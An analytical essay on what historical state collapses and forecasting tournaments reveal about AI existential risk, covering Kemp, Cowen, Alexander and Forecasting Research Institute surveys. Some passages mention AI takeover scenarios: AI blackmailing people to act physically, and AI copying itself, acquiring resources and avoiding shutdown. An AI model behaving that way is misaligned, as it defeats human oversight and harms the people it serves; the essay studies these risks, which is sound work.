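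People who lost power often wrote the surviving accounts of a state's fall. Egyptian poems about the breakup of the Old Kingdom, more than 4,000 years ago, include long complaints that the poor now own beds and tombs. But Ankhtifi, a provincial governor at the time, probably gained from the pharaoh's fall. He had an inscription carved in his tomb that describes people so hungry that they ate their children and presents him as the region's savior. Archaeologists have found little sign of mass starvation, but they have found that ordinary people's tombs became richer and more common.

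Archives and stone monuments also make some societies far more visible than others. Around 90% of the Roman Empire's people were farmers, but archaeologists know its palaces and city centers best, so the fall of a palace can look like the collapse of a whole society. People who moved from a city to the countryside left fewer traces there, so an abandoned city can look like evidence of mass death even if most of its residents moved away. Peoples without a state or a written language may hardly appear in the record, and a village of wooden houses may fail without leaving any evidence.

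Kemp's correction also has a survivorship problem, because collapse may have been good for many survivors without being good for everyone who went through it. Slashdot's *History is best told as a story of organised crime* quotes an interview in which he says that people became taller and healthier after the fall of Rome. Measurements of the people who lived afterward leave out those who died during the fall, and survivors can eat better because fewer people share the land. The Somali figures likewise compare the old regime with conditions ten years later, after roughly 200,000 Somalis had died in the famine of 1992.

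The losses also varied by place. A woman born in Roman Britain in 360 could have seen large towns, coins and soldiers disappear before she turned sixty. An aristocrat in southern France over the same years would mainly have seen a change in who collected the taxes. Cahokia, a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people near the Mississippi, lost half its population within fifty years, and a little over a century later the whole region was empty.

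Kemp's main explanation for collapse is inequality, which he says rose before the fall of the Maya, China's Han dynasty and the western Roman Empire. These cases are limited evidence that inequality caused collapse, because it may also have risen in states that did not fall. If nine in ten premodern states grew more unequal over time, about nine in ten collapses would follow rising inequality even if inequality had no effect. Washington State University quotes one of Scheffer's coauthors, the archaeologist Timothy Kohler, who says that droughts and other shocks are often triggers whose effect depends on a society's internal condition. This is plausible, but the lifespans of states alone can't confirm it.

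### From regional collapses to a linked world

When past societies collapsed, their neighbors usually survived. Around 1200 BCE a network of trading states in the eastern Mediterranean broke down within a century, and the Greeks lost the use of writing. They regained it several centuries later by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, who had continued to write. The optimistic argument depends on this kind of help from neighbors, and on people being able to go back to farming.

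Both are less certain today. Kemp points out that more than half of humanity now lives in cities and that wheat, rice and maize supply about two-thirds of the world's food energy. The average European uses around 230,000 calories a day, including fuel and electricity, compared with about 4,000 for an ice-age hunter-gatherer. Penguin, describing Kemp's book, says a future collapse would probably be "global, swift and irreversible."

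Links between regions can make a worldwide collapse much more likely. Suppose the world has ten regions, each with a 20% chance of collapsing this century. If the regions are independent, the chance that all ten collapse is about 1 in 10 million. If they always collapse together or not at all, it is 20%. Even a 1% chance of a shock that brings down every region at once would be about 100,000 times the risk from independent collapses. Links might have this effect even if they also made each region safer, perhaps by cutting its own risk from 20% to 10%.

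Recovery might also be easier than it was for the Greeks, since libraries and computers worldwide hold copies of the same knowledge. Air travel spread Covid-19 within weeks, but international trade later delivered vaccines. Kemp gives good reasons for his warning that a global collapse would be swift, but no historical case supports his claim that it would be irreversible. In a University of Exeter statement, Scheffer says more cautiously that modern societies differ from premodern ones but are not "immune to the mechanisms" that brought those down.

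### Whether any collapse resembles losing control to AI

The fall of Cahokia or the western Roman Empire is the wrong kind of event to count when judging the risk of an AI takeover, because a system of power falls apart in a collapse, while a takeover would create a new and stronger one. Annexation is a closer comparison, because a more capable outsider takes control of a society that may be working well.

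The closest cases may be those in which rulers lost power to their own servants. In 1250 the Mamluks, slave soldiers whom Egypt's sultans had bought and trained, killed the sultan and took over the state. The sultans had made these soldiers strong because they were useful, and had relied on their loyalty. But the Mamluks still needed Egypt's farmers for food and taxes. Kemp observes that a ruler's power depends on the size, skills and health of the population. AI might stop needing people, so the survival of ordinary Egyptians is weak evidence that people would survive an AI takeover.

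Kemp links AI to collapse through competition between companies and countries, which he says also produces nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. He considers work on controllable AI useful but too short-term, because competition would keep producing new dangers. He notes that diplomacy in the 1980s led to cuts of about 80% in nuclear stockpiles, but that new arms races have followed. El Podcast lists regulating AI among the reforms he supports. His argument about competition could be right whatever the average lifespan of a state, and knowing that states last about three centuries doesn't help anyone estimate whether developers will lose control of an AI system.

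### The calm since 1945

The economist Tyler Cowen uses the past differently. Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, an essay he first published that March, warns against treating recent decades as normal. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Since the Second World War, most Americans have lived in physical safety under American dominance, without truly radical technological change.
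2. This was a bubble "outside of history," and AI is ending it.
3. Nobody can predict the long-term effects of a radical technology, as nobody foresaw those of the printing press.
4. Every specific prediction about AI, including human extinction, is therefore unlikely to come true.

Cowen concludes that society should "take the plunge," and says that this becomes more obvious the longer the historical perspective.

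A forecaster who looks only at the years since 1945 will underestimate the chance of upheaval, though people disagree about when the calm ended. The economics writer Noah Smith (2023) replied that radical technological change had already been under way for more than a decade. But a longer window makes disasters, as well as progress, look more normal. Cowen himself mentions that the printing press may have contributed to Europe's wars of religion.

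In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that not knowing what AI will do is no reason to think it is safe. If astronomers spotted an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth, he writes, people wouldn't conclude that it was safe just because they had no idea what it would do. If Cowen is instead relying on a base rate of about 0% for inventions that killed everyone, the result is reference class tennis, because someone can answer that more intelligent human species have replaced less intelligent ones about 100% of the time. Alexander doesn't endorse either figure, and the 100% is too high in any case, since some of those species may have evolved into their successors rather than died out because of them.

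Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of a great many possible outcomes. Alexander replies that anyone can list a hundred things the aliens might want and put the chance of an attack at 1%, or list two hundred and put it at 0.5%. The length of the list is not evidence of how likely each item is.

Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty has a similar flaw. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. Applied separately to "AI will kill everyone," "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little," the rule gives probabilities that add up to 150%, although at most one can be true. He accepts that his estimate of a 33% chance of extinction has to rest on specific arguments about AI.

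Cowen's case is better as a warning against long chains of speculation, where each step adds another chance of error. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI* points out a limit to this warning. Engineers can say that a reactor design might melt down without being able to predict how nuclear power will affect society. Similarly, a researcher can find that a training method produces deceptive AI systems without knowing what the economy will look like in 2100.

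Cowen himself expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, so he does not stay agnostic. He adds that the old calm is ending anyway, so we cannot keep things as they are. But governments and companies can still choose how fast to develop AI, and to prefer one speed they have to judge which is more dangerous. Cowen says nobody can make that kind of estimate.

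## How far ahead the question looks and how it is worded

Other people do make such estimates, and their answers differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

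The Institute then tried again with fewer people and much more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Twenty-two people took part over eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the Institute expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with an opponent and tried to summarize the opponent's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

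The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

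The Institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how opinion divides among experts in general. The gap remained even after a lot of discussion, which is more informative. Misunderstanding doesn't explain it, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Different values probably don't explain it either. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on a popular podcast, also finds that the two sides differ mainly over causes and predictions rather than morals.

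Adversarial collaborations between academics seem to change more minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted and 24% that they had not, while most of the rest said it was complicated. But academics can often test their theories by running a study together, which isn't possible for predictions about the year 2100.

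### One disagreement, four questions

Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This is narrower than the usual meaning because it excludes a future in which AI takes permanent control but leaves billions of people alive and fairly prosperous. One concerned participant lowered their estimate of catastrophe by moving some of the probability to "takeover."

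The Institute also asked about broader outcomes and a longer forecast horizon. The "bad outcomes" in this table are extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10:

| Question about AI | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 points |
| Death of more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 points |
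| Any of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 points |
| Any of the bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 points |

The two groups nearly agree in the last row, but that question has a broader outcome and a longer horizon than the first. Broadening the outcome while keeping the date at 2100 reduces the ratio between their estimates from 167 to 4.6, and extending the horizon then reduces it to 1.3. In percentage points, however, the broader outcomes widen the gap and only the longer horizon narrows it. The ratio is more useful for judging whether sceptics think the danger is negligible, while the percentage-point gap is more useful for deciding how much to spend on preventing it.

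The groups also expect the danger at different times. Dividing each median by the number of years it covers gives a rough yearly figure:

| Period | Concerned | Per year | Sceptics | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2100 | 35% | 0.45% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 0.03% | 12% | 0.12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 0.001% | 20% | 0.02% |

The sceptics' figures add up to more than 30% because each one is a separate median. The yearly risk they estimate is highest in the twenty-second century, and after 2200 it is about 20 times the concerned group's estimate. A forecaster who reads only the estimates for 2100 would therefore mistake many of the sceptics for people who think AI is safe, even though several of them said that even a 1% risk was far too high.

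The largest disagreement over timing was about when AI will displace humans as the main force in events and hold as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never." Yet both groups thought "powerful AI," which outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields, was very likely by 2100. The sceptics gave it a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%.

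The 405-year gap comes mostly from disagreement about what happens after AI becomes very capable. The sceptics expected that many important tasks would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They put a 20% chance on people developing powerful AI by 2100 but not using it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. Concerned participants replied that AI could act in the physical world by paying or blackmailing people, and that AI as capable as humans would quickly speed up AI research.

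### Two starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the dispute to assumptions that go beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so rapid human extinction would be very surprising. The concerned group started from the idea that more capable species displace less capable ones, as humans displaced large mammals on most continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this standard to the claim that AI would kill a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group applied it to the claim that people would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves.

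The starting point also affects how people set up the arithmetic. Many sceptics listed things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five, each with a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of extinction is about 3%. Concerned participants more often listed things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. Five of those with the same odds make the chance of extinction about 97%. Multiplying is correct in both cases, so the argument should be about whether every item on a list is necessary. Some of a sceptic's items may not be if AI could cause extinction by several routes, and the same is true of a concerned forecaster's items if one successful safeguard could make up for the failure of another.

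A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned group needs long theoretical arguments because it predicts a break with the past, while sceptics can point to the historical record. Another replied that needing such arguments doesn't make them more reliable, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. That warning is fair, but the record supports the sceptics only if it comes from a suitable reference class. The species comparison also relies on the record, and one concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

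The two groups also disagreed about economic growth. The sceptics gave a 2% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, and the concerned group gave 43%. The highest estimate among the sceptics was 11%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 15%. But such growth might not bring their views closer together. Across both groups, ten people said it would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought fast growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show how powerful the AI had become.

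The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would reduce the disagreement. The best one was whether METR, the group that measures AI's task time horizons, or a similar organization would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate the effect on a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. A yes would widen the gap to about 30 percentage points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic would barely move, while a no would narrow it to about 19. The pair's combined estimate of the chance of a yes is 22%, so the gap should shrink by only about 5% on average.

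Other sceptics would react more strongly. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if the answer were yes, but thought a yes only 1% likely. This is still useful because the sceptics named evidence that would change their minds.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, including four about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

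| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. In 2022, superforecasters expected an AI system to win Olympiad gold in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Each of the four results in the table favors the experts by between two and four to one. Multiplying these ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that exaggerates the evidence because rapid improvement in language models drove all four results.

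The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but their forecasts were more accurate only for AI.

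Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This somewhat supports the sceptics' view that the world usually changes slowly, at least over three years. But the Institute notes that many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules.

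These results leave the argument about 2100 unsettled. The Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risk. The AI forecasts were about how fast AI would improve, and the later collaboration showed that sceptics could expect powerful AI this century and still think extinction very unlikely. The results do weaken the sceptics' argument that AI takes longer to develop than experts think. They provide much less evidence about whether AI will have dangerous goals or whether people will stop it in time.

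To judge long-range forecasts without waiting until 2100, the tournament also asked participants to predict one another's answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. This may mean that the people who best understood other views were less worried. But people often assume that others think as they do, which leads to good predictions only if their own view is common. Someone with an unusually high estimate could therefore do badly on this test even if the estimate was right.

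Selection may also explain part of the gap between experts and superforecasters. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended effective altruism meetups, where extinction risk is a common topic, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

### Panel forecasts from 2026

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, which also rated AI on the Technological Richter Scale, forecast when AGI would arrive. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by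 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The experts' 50% date of 2050 for AGI leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. Including that chance lowers the probability of AGI by 2050 to 40%, which is half of 80%. The overall probability reaches 50% at the date that covers 62.5% of the cases in which AGI does arrive. A straight line between the dates for 50% and 75% puts that at about 2057.

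Superforecasters on this panel no longer expected slower progress than experts did. They thought AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years before the experts' median date. Both groups may still have been too cautious about the near future. When the survey began, their median forecasts for the longest software task AI would complete at that success rate by the end of 2026 were about one and a half hours. Those forecasts rose to about three and a half hours, but before the survey closed, METR had already measured just over three hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

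In May and June the panel turned to disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* counts an event as a catastrophe only if more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. That is a far lower bar than extinction, but still more than 800 million deaths. Participants gave one set of answers for a world in which AI by 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another for a world in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. These are the median expert's estimates for a catastrophe caused by AI:

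| Forecast horizon | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Rapid progress might not cause the whole difference. A forecaster who imagines rapid progress may also imagine weaker regulation or fiercer competition between countries, so slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk to a fifth.

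A risk *P* over *n* years corresponds to a constant yearly risk of:

1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

About 74.5 years remained between the survey and the end of 2100, so a 10% risk over that period is equivalent to a constant risk of 0.14% a year, or roughly 1 in 700. But the experts' other answers imply that the yearly risk changes over time. Under rapid progress, it is about 0.22% up to 2030, 0.21% from then to 2050, and 0.11% for the rest of the century. Under slow progress, it is about 0.02% up to 2030, 0.05% from then to 2050, and 0.02% after that. A single yearly figure leaves out this timing, which matters to anyone deciding when to prepare.

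The panel's answers also depended heavily on what counted as a disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion in damage. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe by the same date at 1% to 5%.

### Per trip or per lifetime

People can respond differently to the same risk when it is stated over a different period. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), tried to explain why few Americans wore seat belts. They estimated that one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over a lifetime of 40,000 trips, these rates give about a 1% chance of dying and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

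In a study of 79 people, one group saw the risks of driving per trip and the other saw them per lifetime. Only about 10% of the first group (4 of 41) thought the information would change their use of seat belts, while 39% of the second group expected to wear them more. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the first group and 78% in the second.

The researchers also told the first group that seat belts were "just not necessary" and the second that they were "quite important," so some people may have followed the advice rather than responded to the figures. The study measured intentions, and the researchers had no assurance that anyone would change their behavior.

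An earlier experiment by Slovic and colleagues supports their explanation that people tend to ignore very unlikely events. People playing a farm management game could pay $500 to insure against each hazard. Two of the hazards had the same expected loss of $495. Only 33% of players insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which would have lost them the farm, while 73% insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980.

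The concerned group's estimate of a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 can also look small when stated as a daily risk. Spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023, it is about 0.29% a year, or 1 in 126,000 a day. That is slightly lower than the seat-belt study's figure for the chance of a disabling injury on a single car trip. Someone alarmed by a 20% risk to humanity might give little thought to the daily figure.

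The best period to use is the one the decision covers. Wearing a seat belt is a habit, so the lifetime risk is more useful than the risk for one trip. A government planning safety research over several decades needs the risk over those decades. A company deciding whether to release one model needs the risk from that model, which neither a yearly average nor a figure for the century provides.

### Two wordings of the same question

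Even when the forecast horizon stays the same, small changes of wording can produce very different answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an AI Impacts survey that asked AI researchers about full automation in two ways. One version asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the other asked when they could do the same for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second milestone should come no later than the first, but the researchers' typical answers put it decades later. People may picture a single task when they read the first version and a whole job, including customers and colleagues, when they read the second. A forecaster who quotes only one date can make the same experts seem much more or much less worried about people losing their jobs soon.

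The general public's estimates of existential risk are even less stable. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median was 5% with one wording, but 1 in 15 million when the question included familiar small risks for comparison. That is a 750,000-fold difference, far larger than the eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters in the tournament. Some people probably say 5% when they mean "unlikely," and the comparisons may help them express how unlikely. But a list of tiny risks can also suggest that the right answer is tiny, so it would be a mistake to treat the lower figure as the public's true opinion.

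The time people spend thinking about a question can affect their answers as much as its wording. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the concerned participants how their estimates of existential catastrophe would change if, by 2030, AI systems had killed people in two separate events, the second deadlier than the first. When participants spent about ten minutes on the question, this was among the developments that would have raised their estimates most, but when they spent about an hour, the median participant said it would lower their estimate, to 17%. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.
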